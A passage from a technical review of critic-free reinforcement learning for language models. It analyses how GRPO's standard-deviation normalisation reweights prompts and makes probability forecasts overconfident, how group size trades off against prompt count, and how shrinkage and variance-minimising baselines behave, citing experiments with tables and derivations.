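Their formulas give the following weights. The main figures are for very large groups, and those in brackets for groups of eight:

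| Method | Climbs approximately | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | $p$ | 1 (0.88) | 1 (0.88) | 1 (0.88) |
| Standardised | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.59 (2.47) | 2 (1.86) | 4.59 (2.47) |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 (6.73) | 2 (1.99) | 1.05 (1.05) |

Raising a success rate from 5 to 10 percent adds as much to the average success rate as raising one from 50 to 55 percent. On the arcsine scale the first improvement counts almost twice as much as the second, and on the log scale about seven times as much.

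Small groups weaken the effect. In the limit of large groups, GRPO gives a prompt at 5 percent 2.3 times the weight of one at 50 percent, but with eight completions the factor is only 1.33. About two thirds of the groups for the harder prompt contain no correct completion and so produce no update. As $p$ falls towards zero, the weight levels off at $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for a group of eight.

Statisticians use the arcsine transformation to even out noise. If a model attempts a problem $n$ times, the noise in its measured success rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is large when $p$ is near 1/2 and small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. After the transformation, the noise is about $1/\sqrt n$ almost everywhere. GRPO's objective therefore measures progress in units of sampling noise, although its designers did not derive it that way.

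Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that as this constant grows, the objective moves towards plain $p$.

All these functions increase with $p$. With only one prompt, maximizing any of them would mean maximizing $p$, and a model that can solve every training prompt would maximize them all by doing so. The choice of function matters when prompts compete, either because the model cannot learn them all or because training stops before it has. Davis and Recht compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar classifiers given enough data. They see no general reason to prefer another function to the plain success rate, but expect the best choice to depend on the task.

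### How much weight moves on real problems

The size of the shift depends on how many prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with published records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They took a prompt's contribution to be proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. These are the resulting shares of the total:

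| Success rate | Mean-centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These shares are for very large groups. Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of eight, a size many developers use, on 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates matched the Big-Math distribution. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the extreme prompts' share of the total update only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. The division therefore moves a few percent of the update at this group size, compared with a tenth for very large groups.

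Both calculations use the policy with one weight per prompt, for which $\nabla_\theta p$ is exactly $p(1-p)$. In a language model, a rarely solved prompt could have a larger or smaller gradient than this formula gives. The simulated prompts also share no weights, so an update that helps one prompt cannot hurt another.

In the same simulation, the prompts that started in the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may simply reflect faster learning, since the division at least doubles the size of every update at a given learning rate. Still, the hard prompts had the most to gain from the division, because their groups are mostly failures and so have small standard deviations.

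However, the division gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones. A prompt that the model solves 95 percent of the time gets the same extra weight as one it solves 5 percent of the time. As training goes on, more of the prompts at the extremes are ones the model has nearly mastered, so the division increasingly rewards removing the last few errors on them. If the aim were to favour hard problems, maximising $\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, would suit it better.

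### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation. According to Bay and Yearick, they had observed that it gives very easy and very hard prompts too much weight relative to medium ones, which they called a question-level difficulty bias. Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), also drops the division by completion length, leaving the mean-centred advantage.

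If the goal of training is to raise the average success rate on the training prompts, GRPO's update is technically a biased estimate of the right direction. But that average is only a proxy for performance on new problems, which is what developers want, and the bias might improve that performance. Bay and Yearick leave open whether it does.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division on different grounds. They argue that dividing by σ approximately follows, for each prompt, a standard rule that sets the step size to one over the curvature. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes as the weights move. Gradient ascent follows the slope at the current point, so a long step can overshoot where curvature is high.

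They prove it for a simplified policy that scores each possible completion from a fixed list of features. At any point, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The logistic curve gives the intuition: it is almost flat in both tails and does its bending in between. Taken alone, this bound would suggest dividing by the variance. But a step also has to be safe at the points it passes through. Within a distance of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/X$ from the starting point, where $X$ measures the size of the features, the bound they prove is

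$$\text{curvature}\le\tfrac52\,X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The reciprocal of this bound is a constant divided by σ, which is GRPO's rule. A step of that size stays inside the region where the bound holds.

From this they derive a guarantee on how fast training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. Dividing by σ multiplies the guaranteed upper bound on the gradient by a factor of $\tfrac52$ times the average standard deviation over prompts and steps. This improves the guarantee when that average is below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20 or above 80 percent. If every prompt stayed at 50 percent, the factor would be 1.25 and the guarantee would be slightly worse. In one of their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor dropped below 1 early and ended at 0.47. A better guarantee doesn't prove faster training, though, because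 either method may do much better than its guarantee.

The proof also assumes exact gradients, a single correct completion per prompt, and prompts whose gradients are orthogonal, meaning that training on one has no effect on the others. The last assumption is central to the dispute. The reweighting is harmless if prompts do not interfere, because a longer step on one leaves the others unchanged. When prompts do interfere, the weights determine which ones improve at the expense of others, and the adaptive step size is the same thing as the difficulty bias. Ge and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start but grew increasingly coupled during training, so their argument is strongest early in a run.

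They offer a variant called IS-GRPO that doesn't need the assumption. It keeps the division but draws prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. A prompt with half the σ gets a multiplier twice as large but comes up half as often. These effects cancel, so the average update again points along the gradient of the mean success rate. IS-GRPO keeps the adaptive step but gives up the arcsine objective, which is a large concession to the critics.

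### Tests on mathematics

Ge and colleagues compared three treatments of the advantage, all with groups of eight and the same optimiser. They divided it by each group's standard deviation, divided it by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, or left it undivided. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is a useful control because it enlarges the updates without changing the relative weights of the prompts.

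Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K went through three phases. For the first 100 steps, the methods had the same accuracy on the training problems. Between steps 100 and 300, success rates began to differ more from problem to problem, and dividing by the group's σ gave higher accuracy than no division. By step 300 the difference was about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. It then narrowed but lasted until training ended at step 500. The control also did worse than per-group division, so larger updates alone do not explain the gain.

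The results for a 7-billion-parameter model depended on the training problems. On a harder set, where many problems were still unsolved, the three treatments ranked in the same order as for the small model on a separate competition test, but this was a single run. On a broader set that the model could already mostly solve, Ge and colleagues ran each method three times, and the differences between the three treatments were within the normal variation between runs. On that set, IS-GRPO kept a small lead over the version with no division, probably because it stops drawing solved prompts.

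They also compared σ with a common proxy for curvature. The correlation was 0.41 when both were measured at the same point in training, but there was no correlation across different points. This supports a fairly loose connection between curvature and σ.

An earlier version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed that dividing by the standard deviation consistently improves stability and convergence. The current version says it helps only when prompts differ in their spread of rewards. That narrower claim fits Davis and Recht's view that no single objective is best everywhere. It also makes the choice of whether to divide look fairly minor for maths problems with fixed answers. There, the choice seems to make a difference of a few points in the middle of training for a small model, and perhaps none for a larger model that already solves most of its training set.

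### Outcomes that depend on chance

So far, each completion has been either right or wrong, and checking it again would give the same result. This does not hold when a model predicts whether an experiment will work, because a forecast of 70 percent can be sensible and still score poorly if the experiment fails.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models on such questions. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that the answer is yes. The reward is $\log\hat p$ if the answer is yes and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is no. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning the average reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one. The training data contain one recorded outcome per question, so all completions in a group are scored against the same outcome.

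Their first experiment used artificial data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random true probability, and drew each question's outcome with that probability. In place of a language model, they used a table that held, for each category, a distribution over 99 possible answers from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, the table ended up at 0.01 for every category with a true probability below one half and at 0.99 for every category above it.

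The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from a large genetic screen. In the screen, biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes in the cell changed. The model was given the name of a gene and 15 marker genes that described a pattern of activity. It had to give the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half of the examples were strong effects, sampled four completions per question, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training. None of the runs divided by completion length, so the GRPO runs with and without σ differed only in whether they divided by σ.

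They measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and comparing each bin's average prediction with how often the event happened. A model that predicts 80 percent for events that happen 60 percent of the time has an error of 0.2. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" case.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, CRISPR | Ranking, artificial | Ranking, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
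|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Without the division, GRPO did as well as the other methods. Clipping did not cause the difference, since results in the artificial experiment were nearly identical with one update per batch, with ten, and with a clip range as narrow as 0.001. Accuracy barely differed between methods because it depends only on whether a prediction falls above or below one half, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

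The CRISPR comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other methods at the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which came after 15 passes through the data. They tested GRPO at the same point to see where its training was heading, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would have shown less overconfidence, but the same trend would still have occurred during training.

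### Why the division makes forecasts extreme

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.7, and half of the completions in a large group predict 0.6 while the other half predict 0.8. The two predictions are almost equally good. The table shows how far the higher one leads the lower one under each possible outcome:

| Lead of 0.8 over 0.6 | Event happens (70%) | It does not (30%) | On average |
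|---|---|---|---|
| In reward | +0.288 | −0.693 | −0.007 |
| In standardised advantage | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

A proper scoring rule penalizes overconfidence by making the higher prediction lose more when the event does not happen than it gains when the event does. But the larger loss also comes with a larger spread of rewards in the group. The standard deviation is 0.347 when the event does not happen and 0.144 when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the larger loss count exactly as much as the smaller gain, so the higher prediction comes out ahead on average because it wins seven times out of ten.

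With groups of two, this is exact for any two predictions. One completion gets +1 and the other −1, so training favors the prediction that scores better more often. If the event is more likely than not, that is the higher prediction, whether the choice is between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.9 and 0.99. Training therefore always favors the more extreme prediction, which is why the artificial model ended at 0.99.

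For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula. Write $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the reward a prediction would earn if the outcome were yes or no, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the policy's average reward in each case, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ for the typical standard deviation in each case. If the true probability is $q$, the expected standardised advantage is roughly

$$q\,\frac{r_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{r_0-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

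Without the division, both divisors disappear, leaving the true advantage times the usual factor of $(G-1)/G$. With the division, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$ once most predictions lie above one half, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The predictions then rise, which widens the gap between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ and weakens the penalty further.

This explains why dividing by the standard deviation is fairly harmless for maths problems with fixed answers. For those problems, the update averaged over groups is a positive weight times $\nabla_\theta p$, so training on each prompt still favours a higher success rate. In forecasting, a single prompt has two divisors, one for each outcome, and unequal divisors change which prediction earns the highest average advantage. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they calculated advantages for the Brier score, which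 penalises the squared error of a forecast. They conclude that designers of training methods should prefer unbiased updates. The evidence supports this conclusion for forecasting, but the maths experiments by Ge and colleagues show that a model can also learn faster with a biased update.

### Distortions other than overconfidence

Overconfidence is not the only possible result. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q(k)$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the policy's scores when $k$ happens, then in large groups GRPO pushes the model towards

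$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. The division reduces the weight of outcomes on which the completions' scores differ widely and increases the weight of those on which they differ little.

In the example with a true probability of 0.7 and predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, the target is about 0.85. When the predictions rise to 0.8 and 0.9, the target rises to about 0.93. If the model instead starts on the wrong side of one half, with predictions of 0.2 and 0.4, the scores vary more when the event happens, and the target is about 0.49, which is too cautious. The distortion turns into overconfidence only after the predictions pass one half. With three or more outcomes, it can also shift probability from one outcome to another.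 Ye and colleagues prove that the forecast gets sharper whenever more likely outcomes have smaller score spreads.

The formula describes the pull for a fixed policy and fixed evidence. The target moves as the policy changes, so the formula doesn't predict where training will end. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the division in practice by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searches a dated news archive, reads articles, and gives a probability for every possible outcome. Their own method, AlphaBet, leaves out the division. They trained the model with and without it for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, using groups of 16.

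All four versions were tested on 3,188 forecasts about 230 later events. Brier scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and log scores are better the closer they are to zero.

| Reward in training | Division by σ | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

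The division made both scores worse under both rewards. With the Brier reward, about half of the difference in Brier score comes from the 121 invalid forecasts, each of which gets the worst possible score. Without them, the Brier score would be about 0.714 instead of 0.763. With the log reward, invalid forecasts are too rare to matter, and the gap of 0.09 comes almost entirely from worse probabilities. That model did worse than GLM-4.5-Air before training (0.731) and about as badly as a forecaster that gives every outcome the same probability (0.771).

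When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the scores still differed significantly, but the share of events where the model's top choice was correct did not. Most of the damage was to calibration, with the model becoming overconfident, as in the two-outcome experiments. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between training runs, so another pair of runs might show a larger or smaller gap. But the same result appeared under two rewards, in a model more than 20 times the size of the one in the CRISPR experiment.

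## How many samples per prompt the baseline needs

A baseline computed from a few completions is noisy. In a group of two, the RLOO baseline for each completion is the other's reward, so on a prompt that the policy solves 75% of the time, the baseline is either 1 or 0 rather than the expected reward of 0.75. This adds noise to the update without changing its average. A developer with a fixed number of completions therefore has to choose between sampling more per prompt to reduce that noise and training on more prompts.

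### The price of estimating the mean

Let $v$ be the variance of the reward on one prompt. If the algorithm knew the exact mean reward $V$, the advantage $R_i-V$ would have variance $v$. The RLOO baseline $b_i$ averages $G-1$ independent rewards, so it has variance $v/(G-1)$. It is also independent of $R_i$, so the two variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i-b_i)=v+\frac{v}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,v.$$

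The variance is double at $G=2$, a third higher at $G=4$, 14 percent higher at $G=8$ and 7 percent higher at $G=16$.

The noise in the update itself grows by about the same factor. Zhou and colleagues show this using the fact that the RLOO update is a U-statistic, an average over pairs of completions. A standard decomposition of U-statistics splits it into three parts:

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\nabla_\theta V+\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i\big[(R_i-V)s_i-\nabla_\theta V\big]}_{\text{noise with a perfect baseline}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(R_j-V)\,s_i}_{\text{noise from estimating the baseline}}.$$

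The true gradient comes first. The middle part is the error that would remain if an oracle supplied $V$. The last part multiplies one completion's luck by another completion's gradient, and it averages to zero because the two are independent. The two kinds of noise are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{trace}\,\Sigma_{\text{oracle}}}{G}+O\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}{G^2}\right),$$

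where $\Sigma_{\text{oracle}}$ is the covariance of one completion's contribution when the baseline is perfect, and the trace adds up the variances over all the model's weights. The cost of estimating the baseline shrinks with $G^2$ and the rest only with $G$. As groups grow, the method therefore approaches one with a perfect value function.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model with worked examples in its prompt. With eight completions per question, the error was close to the oracle's, and with 32 or 64 it was nearly indistinguishable from it. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every setting.

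### More samples or more prompts

A batch has another source of noise. Different prompts pull the weights in different directions, and a batch contains only $B$ of them. Adding this to the errors above gives a total of the form

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradients of different prompts disagree, $c_2$ the noise with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ the noise from estimating the baseline. If the number of completions per step is fixed at $N=BG$, this becomes $(c_1G+c_2+c_3/G)/N$. Larger groups make the last term smaller but leave room for fewer prompts. The total is smallest at

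$$G^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1},$$

which depends on the model and the data but not on $N$ or on the number of training steps.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, independently drawn prompts, an expected reward that changes smoothly with the weights, a suitably small or decaying learning rate, and a condition under which the gradient is zero only at the best policies. The main analysis leaves out the division by σ, repeated optimiser steps on one batch and the KL penalty. $G^*$ minimises an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, so the actual best group size could differ.

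To test the rule, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 completions per step and group sizes from 4 to 128, five times each. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, though not at step 200. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once per setting on MATH, a set of competition problems, with these accuracies in percent:

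| Completions per step | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best group size is 64 in two rows and 128 in the third, a difference the paper tentatively attributes to the limited supply of prompts. But these single runs are too noisy to locate an optimum. Scores in the top row rise and fall by up to three points between neighbouring sizes, where the theory predicts a single peak, and quadrupling the completions per step did not raise the best score.

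The theory also gives a reason to expect small differences. If reward is unrelated to the length of the log-probability gradient, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are roughly equal, since both come to about the reward variance times the mean squared length of $s$. A best size of 32 would then make $c_1$ about a thousandth of either. With the exact last term, which has $G(G-1)$ in place of $G^2$, the noise at a fixed number of completions compares with the minimum as follows:

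| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variance | 88% | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 7% |

Using anywhere from 8 to 128 samples per prompt gives results within about 8 percent of the best. Distinguishing 16 samples from 64 by test accuracy would take far more than five runs.

### Group size and the standardised update

Bay and Yearick derive a different rule, in which the number of samples depends strongly on the success rate $p$. They ask how large a group must be before the average standardised update reaches a given fraction of its large-group value. For 95 percent, a prompt with $p=0.5$ needs 11 samples and one with $p=0.05$ needs 69. For 99 percent, the numbers are 51 and 273. Their approximation for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is

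$$G\approx\frac{1}{8\varepsilon\,p(1-p)},$$

which is too low for very easy and very hard prompts (53 instead of 69 in the example), because it underestimates how often all completions in a small group agree.

These numbers describe the average of the update, whereas Zhou and colleagues' rule concerns its noise. RLOO has the correct average at every group size. Dividing by σ makes the average depend on $G$, and only large groups give the full weighting of the arcsine objective. Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size uses too many samples on medium prompts and too few on very hard or very easy ones. That follows if the goal is the large-group weighting, but a developer who wants to raise the plain success rate has no reason to aim for that weighting.

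In a group of two with mixed rewards, σ is always 1/2, so dividing by it turns the mean-centred advantages of ±1/2 into ±1, exactly the RLOO advantages. Apart from clipping and length division, the average update from groups of two is therefore exactly the policy gradient, even though they do badly by the 95 percent measure, reaching half of the large-group update at $p=0.5$ and 22 percent at $p=0.05$.

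### Training with pairs

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, compared GRPO with groups of 2 and 16. They trained two Qwen models and a third model, DS-1.5B, on MATH and on a subset of DAPO-Math, another collection of maths problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging 32 attempts per problem. These are the averages over the benchmarks:

| Model and training set | Untrained | G = 2 | G = 16 | Hours, G = 2 | Hours, G = 16 |
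|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs kept 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the completions and about a fifth of the training time. That figure includes performance the model already had before training. Pairs kept between 85 and 103 percent of the improvement over the untrained model. They also did about as well as groups of 16 in training curves for programming and for geometry problems with images.

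Because the two settings used different numbers of completions, the experiment shows how little was lost by sampling less, but not which group size is best for a given budget. This difference in completions also weakens Wu and colleagues' response to a concern about hard prompts. They prove that eight pairs spread over training are at least as likely to contain a correct answer as one group of 16, provided the success rate never falls below its starting value. But the proof compares equal numbers of attempts, and in the runs above each prompt got only an eighth as many attempts with pairs as with groups of 16. In a longer run on MATH, where they sampled again whenever a pair gave no signal, pairs overtook groups of 16 in less time.

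They see the results as evidence that groups work by contrasting correct answers with incorrect ones rather than by estimating a baseline accurately. They compare GRPO to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse answers. Gradients for answers to the same prompt have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the shared noise. If their correlation is $\rho$, subtracting the best multiple of the incorrect gradient leaves $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of the correct one. This explanation is helpful and compatible with the one based on baselines, since both describe the same RLOO update. The ordinary variance calculation already allows for groups of two, with about twice the noise, and the experiments suggest that training at these settings tolerates that much.

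### Borrowing from other prompts

Another way to get a steadier baseline from a small group is to use the rest of the batch. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, mix the leave-one-out mean of a prompt's own completions with the mean reward $\bar R_{\text{other}}$ of all the other prompts:

$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j+\lambda\,\bar R_{\text{other}}.$$

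The idea comes from a surprising result in statistics from the 1950s. Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more means at once from normally distributed data, pulling all the estimates towards a common value reduces the total squared error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. Rewards of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive the best mixing weight afresh:

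$$\lambda^*=\frac{B-1}{B}\cdot\frac{v_2}{v_2+s_2},$$

where $v_2$ is the average reward variance within a prompt divided by $G-1$, and $s_2$ is the variance of the true success rates across prompts.

In a large batch where half the prompts have a success rate of 0.25 and half have 0.75, the reward variance is 0.1875 within each prompt and 0.0625 across prompts. With four completions per prompt, $v_2$ is also 0.0625, so the best weight on the batch mean is one half. If the other three completions of a 0.75 prompt are all correct, the RLOO baseline is 1, and mixing in the batch mean of 0.5 brings it to 0.75. On average, this mixing halves the baseline's squared error. With 16 completions per prompt, the best weight drops to one sixth.

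Neither mean includes the completion being scored, so the update stays unbiased. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the other prompts for the same reason. Their estimate of $s_2$ uses observed averages, which vary more than the true success rates, so in the example they would get a weight of about 0.3 instead of 0.5. That weight would still reduce the baseline's error by 42 percent.

They compared the method with five other critic-free baselines by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with five runs per setting. It had the highest accuracy at every group size:

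| Completions per prompt | Shrinkage | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 58.9 | 58.3 |

These are small margins. Larger ones appeared on logic puzzles, where accuracy was 4.8 to 15.2 percent higher than with RLOO.

In four comparisons, the variance of the gradient was 11, 17, 32 and 67 percent lower with shrinkage than with RLOO. A better estimate of the mean can't fully explain the 67 percent reduction, because under the approximation above even a perfect mean removes only half of the variance from groups of two, and less from larger groups. The separately trained policies had probably diverged, and a policy that answers more consistently also gives less noisy gradients. Zeng and colleagues tested shrinkage more directly on saved checkpoints, where they estimated the true values by extensive sampling and found that shrinkage brought both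 the baseline and the update closer to them.

### Baselines with less variance than the mean

Even the exact mean reward, as Williams knew, is not the baseline with the least variance. Since the average update doesn't depend on $b$, minimising its variance amounts to minimising $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}=V+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\|s\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

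*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this weighted mean for language models, but the formula is much older. A completion with a longer gradient contributes more noise, so its reward gets more weight in the baseline. The best baseline in the earlier two-answer example lay below the mean because the rarer, worse answer had the longer gradient. The mean is optimal only if reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated. Zhou and colleagues assume no correlation when they prove that large groups are optimal among methods whose baseline depends only on the prompt.

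Measuring $\|s\|^2$ for every completion is expensive, so *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) replaces it with the number of tokens:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i |y_i|\,R_i}{\sum_i |y_i|}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that the shortcut is valid if the gradients of different tokens are nearly orthogonal and similar in norm, because the squared norm of a completion's gradient then grows in proportion to its token count. In a group of eight with two correct completions of 1,000 tokens and six incorrect ones of 4,000, weighting by token count lowers the baseline from 0.25 to 0.077.

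This formula includes the completion's own reward, which is harmless for an ordinary group mean because it only rescales the whole update. Here the scaling factor is one minus the completion's share of the group's tokens, which is 0.96 for the short completions and 0.85 for the long ones. Because the factor varies with length, the update is slightly biased. Leaving out the completion's own reward and length would remove the bias.

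The best weights change again when sampling and training run in parallel, because an older version of the policy then generates the completions. Each completion's importance weight, which corrects for the change in policy, also affects its noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives a baseline that accounts for both this weight and the gradient length. This baseline reduces to the group mean when the completions come from the current policy and their gradients are about equally long.

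### Why the path can differ when the average does not

All of these proposals use the variance of one update as the criterion for a baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that this can be misleading over a whole training run. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$, so $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$ give updates with the same average and variance, but they can lead to different policies.

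Their main example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that picks the best one about 0.6 percent of the time. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which divides the update for a sampled answer by that answer's probability. Some of the 15 runs settled on the answer worth 0.7 when $\epsilon=-0.5$, but all of them reached the best answer when $\epsilon=+0.5$. Some runs also got stuck with the minimum-variance baseline, though none did with the mean reward as the baseline.

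The cause is the one Williams described for two answers. A baseline below 0.7 reinforces the middling answer whenever the policy draws it, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A higher baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just done, so it learns more slowly but keeps trying other answers. Chung and colleagues prove that in this problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure, while a baseline between 0.7 and 1 succeeds with probability 1 despite its higher variance. Standard analyses of noisy optimisation miss this effect because they assume bounded noise, whereas here each update changes which answers the policy samples next and the noise can grow without limit.

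The same pattern appeared in a simulated building with four rooms and goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Low baselines made the agent's choices predictable sooner, and with the lowest one the agent could not reach any goal. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that the natural policy gradient can reach the best policy when the baseline is the mean reward, even though the variance remains unbounded. In that setting the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

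Language models are usually trained with clipped, ordinary gradients, which makes such traps less severe. For the two-answer case, Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient eventually finds the better answer, although it can stay near the worse one for a long time. Rewards of 0 and 1 also give some protection, because the group baseline always lies between them and so drawing an incorrect answer never makes that answer more likely. Partial credit removes this protection, as in the earlier example of a wrong answer rewarded for its format.

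The same work gives a reason for caution with variance-minimising baselines. As a policy comes to favour good answers, their gradient norms shrink, so reward and gradient norm become negatively correlated and $b^*$ falls below the mean. Weighting by response length also lowers the baseline when failed attempts run longer than successful ones. Lowering the baseline made policies commit too early in the small experiments, so the plain group mean may be safer even where it is noisier.

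## When every sample gets the same reward

A group baseline compares completions only with one another, so a prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update when all its completions score the same. If every completion in a group of $G$ earns reward $c$, the mean of the whole group is $c$, and so is the mean of any $G-1$ of its members. The RLOO advantage and the mean-centred advantage are therefore both $c-c=0$, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong.

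GRPO also divides by σ, which is zero here, so its formula gives 0/0. Implementations handle this in one of two ways. Some simply set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does. Others add the usual small constant, here $\delta$, and *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a one-line proof that the result is the same:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\delta}=0.$$

Call a group with identical rewards unanimous, and a group with at least two different rewards mixed.

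Parts of the loss that don't depend on reward still act on a unanimous group. One is the KL penalty, although it has no effect at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Some recipes also include an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's choices varied. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that unanimous groups raise the relative weight of these terms and may make training less stable. If 60 percent of the groups are unanimous, only 40 percent supply a reward gradient, but all of them supply the other terms. Those terms then have 2.5 times as much weight relative to reward as they would in a batch of mixed groups. The Skywork developers therefore removed unanimous groups from their batches.

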